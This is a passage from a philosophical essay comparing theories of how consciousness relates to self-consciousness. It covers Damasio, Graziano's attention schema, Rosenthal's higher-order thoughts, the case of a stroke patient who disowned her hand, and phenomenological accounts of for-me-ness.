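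In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024), Antonio and Hanna Damasio start with something simpler. They identify the first conscious events as homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being, which reflect how well the body is keeping itself alive. When an organism also forms images of its surroundings, the combination gives it a perspective, and this is probably where the self began. They attribute the special character of these feelings to the nerves that serve the inside of the body. Many of these nerves have little or no insulation, and some lie outside the barrier that shields most of the brain from chemicals in the blood, so body and nervous system mix there as they do nowhere else. On this view, an organism might feel hunger before it had a perspective on its surroundings, but it still could not have an experience unrelated to itself, because hunger already concerns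 the organism's own state.

Marchetti objects that Damasio describes bodily feelings as felt without explaining how an organism can feel anything. Damasio concedes in his 2010 book that he has no comprehensive explanation. The details about nerves help show why signals from the stomach differ from signals from the eyes, but they leave open why either should feel like something.

It is also doubtful that bodily feelings come already marked as one's own. Woźniak (2018), in *"I" and "Me"*, describes rare cases of patients who perceive a successfully transplanted organ as a foreign object inside them. He treats this as indirect evidence, since it isn't clear that they feel the organ's signals as someone else's. But if they do, a person can have a feeling from inside the body that doesn't seem to be their own, and Damasio's theory needs a separate explanation of ownership, as Metzinger's does.

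### Awareness as a sketch of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that awareness is the brain's model of its own attention. When a person attends to an apple, her brain's representation of it has outcompeted those of other objects for influence over memory, decisions and movement. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, point out that this would let her report that the apple is red and round, but not that she is aware of it. To report that, she also needs information about herself and about what links her to the apple. The link is attention, and they propose that her brain builds a simplified model of it, the attention schema. The model leaves out neurons and competing signals, which are of no use to her. It represents something like a mind taking hold of an apple, and this is what people describe when they say that they are aware.

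Colour involves a similar simplification. An apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which the brain reduces to red. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, makes the same point about an arm. A man with his eyes shut can tell that his arm is raised and bends in the middle, but he can tell nothing about its blood vessels, and he may still feel the arm after an amputation. Graziano thinks a person's knowledge of her own awareness is equally sketchy. He prefers "caricature" to "illusion" because a caricature depicts something real.

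As with the arm, the brain would need the model for control. In engineering, a controller often works better with a simple model of what it controls, and the brain has to steer attention as well as limbs. If awareness is the model that helps to steer attention, people should still be able to attend to things they are unaware of, but with poorer control. Graziano and Webb find that experiments support the first part well, and that at least some support the second. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) shows how much the theory still has to establish. Evidence that a model of attention improves control does not yet show that people use the same model when they judge that they are aware. The theory needs both claims, and someone could accept the first while explaining awareness differently.

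The theory also gives a different account of how knowing oneself relates to knowing others. Tracking what other people are attending to is useful, as when the driver sees that a pedestrian has noticed only his phone. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, quotes Graziano and his colleague Sabine Kastner as saying that the same machinery computes other people's awareness and one's own. Metzinger explains the understanding of other minds by extending the relation between a self and its objects, whereas Graziano and Kastner explain awareness of oneself as social perception applied to oneself. If they are right, awareness of oneself is no more advanced than awareness of others, and brain damage should tend to impair both together.

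### Whether a self-model is optional

Suppose that the driver is so absorbed in the red light that she has no sense of herself at all. Metzinger can accept this, since the light could be present to her in a world-model without a conscious self-model. Damasio cannot, because he holds that she is conscious of the light only if her brain also represents, in some felt way, how the light affects her body. For Graziano, her awareness of the light consists in a model of her own attention to it, so she could still be aware of the light if she lost her sense of her body or her past, but not if she lost all representation of herself.

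Part of this disagreement disappears if the self-model can be unconscious. Metzinger, who treats steady input from the body as the anchor of the self-model, could accept that an unconscious map of the body, much like Damasio's proto-self, accompanies every experience. He would still disagree with Damasio over whether the person must also *feel* that something is happening to her.

Graziano and Webb say that before a person can conclude that she is aware of an apple, her brain must link models of the self, of attention and of the apple. It isn't obvious why the model of the self is needed. A brain that linked only the other two might support the thought that there is awareness of an apple, without the thought that anyone in particular has it. Some people describe experiences without a self in roughly this way. If Graziano's theory allowed for such a brain, it would be closer to Metzinger's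 than to Damasio's.

### Self-models that nobody is conscious of

All three theories have to explain why a model of oneself should be conscious. A robot arm can keep track of its own joints, and Metzinger grants that many machines model themselves. He also cites a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, roughly that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. If so, a brain that controls a body should contain a model of the body, whether or not anyone is conscious of it.

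Metzinger answers that a self-model produces a felt self only if it is transparent and the system meets all the other conditions for consciousness. But he also says that only conscious representations can be transparent or opaque, so transparency cannot be part of what makes an unconscious model conscious. He raises the threat of circularity himself, and replies that the choice of conditions depends on what one wants to explain. Transparency is necessary for explaining ordinary experience centred on a robust self, but may be unnecessary if one also counts states in which people fully recognise the self-model as a model. This seems to give up transparency as a condition of consciousness in general, leaving only global availability and presence. His view of self-consciousness is little affected. Both remaining conditions also apply to seeing a red light, so the self-model still becomes conscious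 in the ordinary way, and transparency explains why people take the model to be themselves.

He also suggests that a transparent self-model evolved because it stops a regress in which a system could model itself, then model itself modelling itself, and so on forever. But a brain could also stop because it runs out of capacity, as people do when they try to follow what one person thinks that another thinks about a third. The regress is therefore weak evidence that transparency evolved for this purpose.

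Damasio faces the same difficulty, because a map of changes in another map could be as unconscious as the proto-self. In his newer papers he avoids it by treating feelings as conscious from the start, which leaves their consciousness unexplained. Graziano denies that there is a difficulty. He says that nobody becomes conscious of the attention schema, which only supplies the information that leads people to believe and say they are having an experience. Critics can reply that this explains the belief but not the experience. He answers that whatever makes people certain of their experience must also be information in the brain, and that such information never describes its subject perfectly. This argument shows that introspection may mislead people about what experience is like, but it is a less convincing reason to stop asking why experience exists at all.

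### One word for several models

Metzinger says that the information in the human self-model ranges "from the molecular to the social", from the regulation of body chemistry to the understanding of other people. Woźniak collects other researchers' definitions of the self, which include the experience of being a distinct entity with a body, a hierarchy of predictions about the causes of one's sensations, and any process that separates self from non-self. Two theorists who disagree about whether experience needs a self-model may therefore have different models in mind. A contributor to *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, a published dialogue between researchers, similarly complains that Graziano's model of the self seems to combine low-level information about the body with a life story. Infants probably have some sense of self well before they have a life story.

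Graziano could reply that an infant's awareness needs only the bodily part. Metzinger has a more general reply, since he reserves "self-model" for a single integrated representation of the whole organism. A map of one hand doesn't count, and neither does a set of facts about one's past. But some of the parts that he expects to find integrated can apparently occur without the others. Marchetti summarises a review by Millière of cases in which people keep one form of self-consciousness and lose another. In some dreams, people have no body but still think about themselves. Under some drugs, they reportedly lose the sense of having a body and of being anywhere, but still have "I" thoughts. In his summary, Metzinger denies that people ever experience themselves as pure spirits without any location, so he would have to dispute these reports or accept that the core of the self-model need not be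 spatial. Damasio can say that an unconscious proto-self goes on mapping a dreamer's body, but he then has to explain why the dreamer has a conscious self without feeling her body.

Woźniak raises a further worry that no choice of definition removes. William James distinguished the "me", the self that a person is aware of, from the "I" that is aware of it. Woźniak argues that a self-model, however rich, belongs with the "me", because it appears in experience rather than having the experience. Metzinger would say that there is no inner "I", only an organism and its models. They disagree less than this suggests, because Woźniak uses Metzinger's framework to describe the "me" and treats the question of who has experiences as a separate, metaphysical one. On either view, a self-model explains how people come to experience themselves, but not why experiences have a subject in the first place.

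The attention schema is a model of an activity, so it is hard to group with models of bodies or persons. The driver can be aware of the red light without thinking about her attention, because her brain updates the schema automatically, as it does the map of her arm. Graziano accepts that his theory is a kind of higher-order theory.

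## The view that consciousness depends on awareness of one's own states

According to higher-order theories, a perception, thought or feeling is conscious only if the person is aware of having it. In Graziano's version, this awareness is a model of attention. Most higher-order theorists make the broader claim that any conscious state, such as seeing a red light, depends on another mental state that represents it. If they are right, ordinary consciousness depends on some awareness of oneself, and Crick and Koch had the relationship the wrong way round.

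### The argument from unconscious states

The argument begins with mental states that people have without noticing. A driver deep in conversation may arrive home with no memory of the last few miles, though she must have seen the bends and parked cars to avoid crashing. The philosopher David Armstrong used this example in 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. It is not a strong example, because she may have seen everything consciously and forgotten it at once. Neurological patients provide better ones. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the visual cortex, say they see nothing in one region of their visual field, yet they can guess with remarkable accuracy whether a pattern there is horizontal or vertical. A patient known as D.F. could not tell the angle of a slot but could post a letter through it almost normally.

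These patients apparently see something without being aware of seeing it. Higher-order theorists conclude that ordinary sight is conscious because the person is aware of seeing. They start from the *transitivity principle*, that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, support it by imagining someone who says she is in pain but wholly unaware of it. Few people would call that pain conscious.

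Being aware of a state isn't always enough to make it conscious. If a friend tells a man that he is jealous and he believes her, he knows about his jealousy but may still not feel it. So the awareness must seem direct to him, meaning that he doesn't notice any evidence or inference behind it. It must also be awareness of *himself* as jealous. Even if he could sense his friend's jealousy directly, that wouldn't make her jealousy a conscious state. This second requirement brings the self into the explanation of ordinary consciousness.

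The principle may look circular, since it explains consciousness in terms of awareness. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that a person can be aware of something through a state that isn't itself conscious. The people in Pfister's experiment, for example, responded to names they did not know they had seen. If awareness of one's own states can also be unconscious, it can help explain consciousness without presupposing it.

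A person can accept the principle without accepting a higher-order theory. According to the global workspace theory, the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely. Rosenthal (2026) notes in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* that some supporters of this theory also say that people are aware of their conscious states. They deny that this awareness makes the states conscious. Blindsight doesn't settle this disagreement, because a patient who isn't aware of seeing a pattern also can't use the information freely in thought and speech.

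The philosopher Fred Dretske argued against the principle itself. Someone can look carefully at two patterns of spots, one with an extra spot, and see every spot without realising that the patterns differ. Dretske concluded that a person can have an experience without being aware of having it. But someone looking at the patterns could be aware of seeing the extra spot without realising that it makes them differ, so the example doesn't refute the principle.

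### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

In David Rosenthal's version of the theory, which is the best known, the awareness is a thought. *From HOTs to Self-Representing States* (Raymont 2005) quotes his definition, on which a conscious state comes with a "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric thought" that one is in that very state. "Noninferential" means that the thought doesn't seem, to the person having it, to rest on an inference. "Nondispositional" means that she actually has the thought and isn't merely ready to have it. "Assertoric" means that the thought affirms something. The definition requires this because merely wondering whether there is a cat in the room doesn't make anyone aware of a cat.

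Armstrong and William Lycan thought that the awareness was more like perception, an inner sense that scans the mind. Rosenthal objects that each sense brings its own qualities, as sight brings colours, and that nobody finds extra qualities when they become aware of their own seeing. Lycan could reply that people don't notice the qualities of inner perceptions because they aren't aware of having those perceptions, but he has since abandoned the theory. *Experiential Awareness*, a philosophical paper, points out a difference that matters more for self-consciousness. An inner perception could represent the experience alone, whereas a thought of Rosenthal's kind also represents the person who has it.

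The "I" in the thought helps to answer an objection. Thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, so the theory must explain why thinking about a perception would make the perception conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the thought must attribute a state to oneself, and nobody can be in a rock state. But people can be in liver states, and a doctor may truly think "I am metabolising bilirubin" without her liver's activity becoming conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that livers don't cause such thoughts spontaneously. That is true of human livers, but it leaves open what the theory implies for a creature whose liver did cause them spontaneously.

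The thought must also represent oneself *as* oneself, or it would be like the man's thought about the boy in the photograph. The thought "whoever is thinking this very thought is seeing a red light" would meet this requirement, but it would make the driver aware of the thought as well as the light, and Rosenthal needs her to be unaware of the thought. Sebastián, in *Being Self-Involved Without Thinking About It*, describes Rosenthal's solution, in which the thought is simply about her and she is disposed, if the question arises, to identify the person it is about with the person thinking it.

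Sebastián objects that she could raise this question only by becoming aware of the thought. That would take a further thought with its own "I", which would need its own disposition, and so on without end. It is possible to have endlessly many dispositions, since anyone who can add is disposed to answer any number of sums. But people lose track after a few layers of thoughts about thoughts, so the objection has some force.

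On Rosenthal's view, "I" carries very little information. *Awareness and Identification of Self* holds that the self people are aware of is simply the individual who walks, talks, sleeps and eats. A woman who sincerely believes she is Napoleon is wrong about nearly everything she thinks about herself, but according to Rosenthal she can't be wrong that she is the one in pain.

The higher-order thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need another conscious thought about it, and the series would never end. Experience seems immediate because the driver is aware of seeing the light but not of the thought that makes her aware of it. Sometimes the higher-order thought becomes conscious because she has a further thought about it. Then she is introspecting, which means attending to her own experience.

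These thoughts are usually unconscious, so looking inward cannot show that they exist. Rosenthal treats them as theoretical entities and argues for them indirectly. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008) observe that people move so easily between "It's raining" and "I think it's raining" that they often forget which they said. They infer that the thought "I think it's raining" was there all along. But people may simply be able to form that thought very quickly, as with Sartre's man counting cigarettes.

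Another argument comes from wine tasting. Two wines that used to taste the same can taste different once a person learns words such as "oaky", so Rosenthal concludes that thoughts about an experience can change what that experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "oaky" describes the wine, not the experience of tasting it. This objection seems right, since learning the word may improve a taster's perception of wine without involving any thought about perception.

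### One red light at three levels

Rosenthal's theory gives a different analysis of each stage of the driver's evening.

| What happens | The mental states she needs | What she is conscious of |
|---|---|---|
| She brakes for the light while absorbed in conversation | A perception of the red light | The conversation, but not the light |
| She consciously sees the light | The same perception, plus an unconscious thought: "I am seeing a red light" | The light |
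| She notices that she is seeing it | The same perception and thought, plus an unconscious thought that she is having that thought | Her own seeing |

On this theory, introspection repeats the operation that made the driver's perception of the light conscious, much as a calculator can square 3 and then square the result with the same circuits. Ordinary consciousness therefore already depends on representing oneself, though in a very thin way.

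Her later thought, "I am the sort of person who stops", is about her character, not her mental states, so it needs only one further thought to become conscious, just as her perception of the light did. It is richer because it describes her as a person with lasting habits. So on Rosenthal's theory, self-consciousness can grow either by adding another level or by describing the person more fully at the same level.

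The theory says that consciousness requires a representation of oneself, but that representation, such as the thought "I am seeing a red light," is normally unconscious. It would therefore be misleading to say that, on this theory, consciousness requires self-consciousness. The driver can consciously see the light while so absorbed in it that she has no sense of herself, as long as her mind represents her as seeing it. The theory also helps explain why Hume failed to find a self among his perceptions. According to Rosenthal, as Sebastián reports, people are aware of themselves by having thoughts about themselves, so there was no perception of a self for Hume to find.

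Even if thinking about a thought repeats the operation used in thinking about a perception, it could require something more and so involve different parts of the brain. Brown, Lau and LeDoux, in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, suggest that conscious experience and deliberate judgements of one's own confidence share mechanisms in the prefrontal cortex, which may have evolved for monitoring the mind before they came to support consciousness. Rosenthal also treats the two as different capacities. People can be aware of a thought without judging how reliable it is, and they can monitor their thinking unconsciously, as when the solution to a problem occurs to them hours after they stopped working on it.

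### Versions that need less of a self

Someone looking down on a city from a tower sees roads, trees, cars and people all at once. To explain how all of this is conscious, Rosenthal's theory seems to require either a huge number of thoughts or a few very complicated ones. The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed instead that an experience is conscious if it is *available* to the system people use for thinking about minds, even if no higher-order thought occurs. On this view, a complex experience would not require more higher-order thoughts than a simple one.

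Weisberg and Rosenthal answered that being disposed to see something doesn't amount to seeing it, so being disposed to be aware of an experience shouldn't amount to being aware of it. People are also disposed to notice the feeling in their left foot whenever someone mentions it, but the feeling may not have been conscious beforehand. Carruthers replied that availability changes what the experience represents. He compared it with a device that turns a camera's picture into gentle stimulation of a blind person's back. Users at first feel only tickling, but once they learn to control the camera, they experience objects in the space around them. Carruthers thought a perception of red similarly becomes a representation of *seeming* red once the mindreading system can use it.

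Weisberg and Rosenthal defend actual higher-order thoughts by arguing that people take in less detail than they suppose. People see much of a scene in rough groups, such as a clump of trees at the edge of vision. A thought can also cover many shades of colour by comparing them, for example by representing one as darker than another. Both points reduce the number of thoughts needed, though nobody knows how many a brain can handle.

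The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau leaves the "I" out of his theory, perceptual reality monitoring. On this theory, a mechanism in the brain distinguishes signals that reflect the world from noise. When it marks the driver's signal for red as a real perception, she consciously sees red. The mark points to the perception without describing it again, so it requires no concepts and no thought about a person. Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that such a mark could make her aware of being in a state. This may not be a problem for Lau, since he doesn't accept the transitivity principle.

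Lau's theory also lacks Rosenthal's simple account of self-consciousness. If consciousness depends only on checking signals, repeating the check would produce, at most, a check on the first check, not the thought "I am seeing a red light". Something else would have to supply the representation of oneself, which could be a self-model like Metzinger's or a separate mechanism.

In their joint paper, Brown, Lau and LeDoux defend only what most higher-order theories share. They say critics take the "I" in "I see red" too literally, as if every experience involved a conscious self examining its own mind. Some higher-order theorists require only an automatic thought, and others a monitoring process not ordinarily called a thought. The paper also uses the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between *noetic* awareness, such as awareness of facts and perceptions, and *autonoetic* awareness, in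 which a person is aware of herself as the owner of the experience. Brown, Lau and LeDoux suggest that some other primates may have noetic awareness, while perhaps only humans have autonoetic awareness.

This allows for experience without a sense of being its owner. But Brown and colleagues say that an organism consciously experiences something only if it is aware of *itself* as being in the relevant state, so they need a meaning of "itself" that doesn't require a sense of ownership. They also allow that some animals may have a more primitive awareness, for example of their bodies, without any higher-order representation. Either that awareness feels like something, and higher-order theories don't explain all consciousness, or it doesn't, and those animals have no experience of their bodies.

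The philosopher Robert Van Gulick combines the higher-order approach with the global workspace theory. When the brain broadcasts a perception widely, the perception becomes part of a larger state that includes a model of the self and its surroundings. Its role in this state gives the perception its higher-order character, so no separate thought is needed. The driver's awareness of herself is then implicit in how seeing the light connects with her memories, plans and movements. This is close to Metzinger's theory, except that Metzinger treats the self-model as optional.

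The notion of implicit awareness needs limits, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any animal's drinking carries the information that it is thirsty. If that were enough for implicit awareness of thirst, almost every mental state in every animal would be conscious. Van Gulick can appeal to the global workspace to rule out most of these cases, but then broadcasting alone may explain why a state is conscious.

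### Infants and animals

To think "I am seeing green", a creature apparently needs a concept of seeing and a concept of itself. Newborn babies and dogs probably don't have these concepts, and researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees think about experiences as such. If dogs can't have higher-order thoughts, then on Rosenthal's theory a dog with a broken leg feels no pain. Many people think this refutes the theory.

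While he held his own higher-order theory, Carruthers accepted that few animals would qualify as conscious. He suggested that people believe otherwise because they imagine an animal's pain, and since the pain they imagine is conscious, they assume that the animal's pain is too. This shows how the belief could arise even if it were false, but it isn't evidence against the belief. The same reasoning would also cast doubt on whether babies' pain is conscious.

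Most higher-order theorists say instead that the necessary thoughts are simpler than critics suppose. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro proposed in 1996 that an animal could think "this is different from that" about its experiences of red and green. But something has to make this a thought about experiences and not about colours. In 2004 he proposed that animals might have a simple concept of seeing green. However, the simplest concept of seeing requires only tracking where someone's eyes point, which isn't a concept of a mental state. Gennaro later argued that many animals do represent mental states, citing jays that hide their food again after another bird has watched them hide it. He also thinks the "I" in these thoughts can be very simple, such as the idea of this body as opposed to other things. Newen and Montemayor describe a baby who can tell her own movements from other changes, and she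 might have something like this idea.

Rosenthal says that adults need a special "I" because they can also think of themselves by name or description without realising whom they are thinking of. In a passage that Sebastián quotes, Rosenthal argues that babies and animals don't need one. They have no other way of referring to themselves, so it is enough that they distinguish themselves from everything else. Sebastián replies that dogs bark at their own reflections. Such a dog represents itself without recognising itself, as the man did with the photograph. The reply works for dogs, but it wouldn't apply to a newborn who takes no notice of reflections.

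Carruthers has since given up all higher-order theories. He now thinks that first-order states are enough to explain why some perceptions are conscious and others are not. He changed his mind by answering his own earlier arguments for the higher-order approach, not simply as a concession about animals. The conclusion that most animals feel nothing has therefore lost one of its few prominent defenders.

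Making the thoughts simpler allows the theory to count babies and dogs as conscious. But if "I" means only "this body", Rosenthal's claim that consciousness depends on self-awareness becomes much less surprising as well as easier to believe, because almost any animal that moves has to distinguish its body from its surroundings. It remains controversial whether an animal must also represent that body as *seeing* or *feeling* something to be conscious.

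### Being wrong about one's own experience

A thought can be false, so a higher-order thought might misrepresent the state it is about. The driver's visual system might register a green light while her higher-order thought is "I am seeing red", or she might have that thought while in no visual state at all. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that in both cases it would be like seeing red for her, because what an experience is like depends on how she represents her own mind.

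Critics such as the philosopher Ned Block think this undermines the theory. The perception is supposed to become conscious, but here the driver has the same experience without any perception, so her conscious state would be one that doesn't exist. Weisberg and Rosenthal accept this consequence because, in their view, all that matters is that she seems to herself to be seeing red. They compare her to Macbeth, who is aware of a dagger that isn't there.

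The philosopher Richard Brown says that the higher-order state is the one that feels like something. That state does exist, so the paradox disappears. Sebastián's similar solution distinguishes the state a person seems to herself to be in from the state that produces the experience. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that, on Brown's view, being in pain would feel like nothing, and only representing oneself as being in pain would feel like something. Gennaro avoids both problems by requiring the perception and the thought to be present and to match, as parts of one complex state. Other philosophers go further and hold that a conscious state represents itself.

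Rosenthal also points out that his theory doesn't imply that such errors ever happen, and that he could add a rule that they don't. Such a rule would protect the theory without explaining anything. His better argument is that the errors do happen. In experiments on change blindness, people fail to notice a large change in a scene and still seem to see the old version, although their visual systems have registered the new one. But their brains might represent both versions, with only the old one becoming conscious, in which case they haven't misrepresented anything.

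Rosenthal's other example is dental patients who feel pain during drilling although the relevant nerves are dead, apparently because they are frightened and feel the vibration. Once the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. Rosenthal takes this to be a thought about pain without any underlying pain. But fear could also produce a real pain, much as expecting relief can reduce one. Block asks why the mere thought that one is in pain should hurt. It is hard to see how a thought could be as awful as a toothache, and this objection is better than the puzzle about nonexistent states.

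If Weisberg and Rosenthal are right about the cases with no perception, self-representation both makes experiences conscious and fully determines what they are like. Seeing red, so far as it feels like anything, would then be a way of representing oneself, and Crick and Koch's special case would be the general one. If Gennaro is right, self-representation is only part of what consciousness requires.

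### A touch in someone else's hand

After a stroke in the right half of her brain, a woman known as FB believed that her left hand belonged to her niece. This kind of delusion about a part of one's own body is called somatoparaphrenia. *Mental ownership and higher-order thought* (Lane and Liang, 2010) describes experiments in which an Italian team touched the hand. FB felt nothing when they told her they were about to touch her own hand, but felt the touch when they said they would touch her niece's. She knew who she was, where she was and what day it was.

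Rosenthal holds that people can be wrong about what state they are in, but not about whose state it is. According to this principle, which he calls thin immunity, nobody can represent their own conscious pain as belonging to someone else. Lane and Liang think that FB represented a touch she felt as belonging to someone else. She was conscious of the sensation, but in their view her higher-order thought didn't represent her as the one who had it.

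According to Lane and Liang, Rosenthal replied that a sensation can belong to someone because they feel it or because it seems to be located in their body. People who feel pain in a missing arm are wrong about where the pain is but not about who feels it. He argued that FB felt the touch as her own sensation, located in her niece's hand.

Lane and Liang reply that Rosenthal assumes what he needs to prove when he infers from FB's direct awareness of the touch that she was aware of it as hers. They also find the comparison with missing limbs unhelpful, because where a sensation is and who has it are different matters. Their best point is that Rosenthal allows higher-order thoughts to be wrong about every feature of a state, and even about whether it exists, so it seems arbitrary that they should never be wrong about its owner.

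Rosenthal could answer that the "I" in the thought refers automatically to whoever is thinking it. But the letter "A" in Anscombe's imaginary community also referred automatically to its user. Automatic reference would guarantee that FB's thought was about her, but not that she represented herself as herself.

The case is ambiguous. FB's delusion was about a hand, and people can apparently feel a touch in a limb that doesn't seem to be theirs, so Rosenthal's reading is at least as plausible as the other. Lane and Liang wish that someone had asked her, "Are you sure it is you who is feeling your niece's sensation?" Asking other patients such questions would be practical, since by some reports as many as 8% of those with a recent stroke on the right side have the condition. A similar problem arises when some people with schizophrenia say that certain thoughts of theirs are not their own.

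Even if FB did feel a touch that seemed to be someone else's, this would refute only one part of the higher-order approach, Rosenthal's claim that each conscious state comes with a thought about oneself as its owner. She was still aware of the touch, so an inner perception that represents just the sensation could explain her experience, as could Lau's mark on the signal. Many phenomenologists would agree with Rosenthal that FB experienced the touch as her own, but would deny that a separate thought made it so.

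## The view that self-consciousness is already part of consciousness

Phenomenologists think the touch in the "niece's" hand was FB's own simply because she felt it, and that a thought of the kind Rosenthal describes could only register this. If they are right, any conscious creature already has a basic self-consciousness, with nothing added to ordinary consciousness.

### What "for me" adds

In *For-Me-Ness*, the philosophers Dan Zahavi and Uriah Kriegel compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The two experiences have different objects, and seeing feels different from remembering. But in both cases there is something it is like *for the person* to have the experience, and Zahavi and Kriegel hold that this is true of every possible experience. They call this common feature for-me-ness, also known as mineness.

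Zahavi and Kriegel claim that being for someone is part of how an experience feels. This goes beyond the trivial claim that every experience happens in someone. Their best evidence is a comparison with blindsight. A patient with blindsight has information in his brain about a pattern, but the pattern doesn't appear *to* him as it does to someone who sees it consciously.

Defenders of this view say that for-me-ness belongs to how a person experiences things, and is not a feeling of a self alongside the taste of lemon or the smell of mint. Tastes and smells vary while for-me-ness stays the same, so Hume could not have found it by looking for one more perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to belief. Anyone who believes that it is raining takes it to be true that it is raining, but she need not be thinking about truth. Similarly, a red light can appear to a driver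 without her thinking about herself.

Phenomenologists also appeal to the difference between being sad and seeing that a friend is sad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who denied for-me-ness would have to say either that she has no access to her own mind or that she knows it exactly as she knows other people's. There seems to be another option, which is that she has special access to her own states but they don't feel like her own. A smoke alarm responds to a fire in its own house and not to a fire next door, though the alarm experiences nothing. Special access to one's own states therefore doesn't show that they feel like one's own. The comparison with blindsight is a better argument for for-me-ness.

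Zahavi and Kriegel say that for-me-ness doesn't require the ability to think of oneself as oneself, or even awareness of one's experiences as one's own, so they ascribe it to every conscious animal. Indian philosophers debated a similar idea long before. The Buddhist thinker Dignāga argued that awareness is reflexive, or aware of itself, partly because people remember seeing a thing as well as the thing itself. Others in the tradition compared awareness to a lamp that lights itself as it lights the room. Candrakīrti and other Buddhists rejected the theory.

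### Whether the awareness was there all along

Defenders of this view still rely heavily on an argument that Johann Gottlieb Fichte gave in the 1790s. If a woman looking at a portrait became self-conscious only when she reflected on her looking, her reflection could make her self-conscious only if it were self-conscious too. It would then need a further reflection, and so on without end. Zahavi concludes that her looking must have included some self-consciousness before she reflected on it.

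Rosenthal stops the regress of higher-order thoughts by allowing the thought that makes a state conscious to be unconscious itself. Phenomenologists answer that this explains nothing, because it is unclear why one unconscious state should make another conscious just by being about it. The complaint is reasonable, but saying that consciousness includes self-awareness by its nature doesn't explain how anything comes to be conscious either.

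Schear (2009), in *Experience and self-consciousness*, objects that the argument gives no reason to believe in a second kind of self-consciousness. He draws on the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who asked how a person could know "I see a canary" by picking out someone who sees a canary and recognising that person as herself. To recognise the person, she would need to know something about them that she already knew about herself, and the same question would arise about that earlier knowledge. At some point she must know something about herself without recognising anyone. Schear infers that thoughts containing "I" are direct from the start. On his view, the regress comes from the mistaken assumption that reflection requires recognising oneself, and without that assumption there is no need to posit a background awareness.

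Zahavi's other main argument is a version of Sartre's example of a man counting cigarettes. If someone interrupts a reader to ask what she is doing, she can say at once that she is reading and has been for some time, so Zahavi thinks she must have been aware of it all along. Schear replies that she could also say at once that the world is more than five minutes old, yet nobody thinks the world's age was a faint part of her experience of the novel. He suspects that phenomenologists reason like someone who thinks his refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door, since asking the reader what she is doing may be what makes her aware of it.

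Zahavi and Kriegel find the comparison unfair. The reader has had plenty of time to learn that the world is old. But if someone knocks on her door, she can report that she hears knocking as soon as she hears it. She doesn't discover separately that she is hearing it. They argue that she could report such a new fact so quickly only if she were already conscious of it.

Schear could say that a person doesn't need to be conscious of her hearing. When someone asks whether she can hear a knock, she can listen for knocking and answer yes if there is any. Zahavi and Kriegel would reply that she learns only about the door this way, not about her own mind. Dretske accepted a similar consequence. He held that everything a person is aware of would be the same if she had no experience at all, so nothing she is aware of shows her that she is conscious. Zahavi and Kriegel think this is wildly implausible,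 and their position is stronger here, because people do seem to know that they are conscious, and a theory on which they are only guessing has a lot to explain.

Schear's own explanation is that adults can always think about their experiences in the first person, whether or not they are doing so. Zahavi and Kriegel say that such an ability must rest on something actual, as a vase is fragile because its glass is thin, and that this basis is for-me-ness. But the basis of an ability to think "I am reading" needn't be a faint awareness of oneself reading, just as thin glass isn't a faint kind of breaking. It could be an unconscious arrangement in the brain. Zahavi and Kriegel have a stronger point about creatures that can't think in the first person, such as babies. Schear's explanation doesn't apply to a baby's experiences, so he needs to say either that they are nobody's or that something else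 makes them the baby's own. He could say that they are the baby's simply because they happen in the baby, but that is the trivial reading again.

Schear also takes a contrast from Sartre. A woman absorbed in a novel is conscious of the hero and the plot. Late at night, when she is tired and the words begin to tremble, she still follows the story but is also aware of herself as somebody struggling to read it. Zahavi cannot use this seemingly good illustration of background self-awareness, because he thinks the absorbed reader is self-aware too. He and Kriegel prefer to say that self-consciousness varies in strength. It is strong in someone on a ten-metre diving board trying to talk himself into jumping, and weak in someone absorbed in a film, who retains only for-me-ness.

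This reply protects the view but makes it harder to support. If for-me-ness never disappears from experience, we can't find out what it contributes by comparing experiences that have it with experiences that lack it. We can only compare conscious experiences with unconscious states like those in blindsight, and a critic can say that this comparison shows for-me-ness to be just another name for consciousness.

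Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, had a more specific account of how experience includes awareness of itself. When someone hears a melody, she retains the note that has just sounded, as just past, and anticipates the next. Husserl thought that in retaining the note she also retains her own hearing of it, and so is aware of her experience while she is having it. His description of hearing a melody seems right, but retaining the note may be enough to hear a melody, and Husserl needs a further argument to show that she retains the hearing as well.

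### States that represent themselves

Franz Brentano, who taught Husserl, agreed that listening to a melody includes awareness of listening, but he thought this awareness had an object. In his 1874 account, a single act of hearing has the sound as its primary object and itself as its secondary object. Husserl and Sartre objected that people simply live through their experiences and don't observe them in this way unless they stop to reflect.

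Kriegel has revived Brentano's side of the dispute, although he and Zahavi jointly defend for-me-ness. On his self-representational theory, a conscious perception of a tone represents both the tone and itself. He regards awareness without an object as a last resort, because he thinks it makes self-awareness a mysterious inner glow. But he admits that a conscious state is much more closely related to its awareness of itself than a representation usually is to what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this makes it hard to see how much still separates him from the phenomenologists.

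The theory has a clear advantage over Rosenthal's. A state that represents itself always has an object, whereas a separate higher-order thought may not, and it can make a person aware of her perception without a second state. But the sentence "This sentence has five words" is also about itself, and no one thinks it is conscious. Replacing "five" with "six" makes the sentence false, though it is still about itself. So the fact that a state represents itself doesn't guarantee that it is conscious or that it represents itself correctly.

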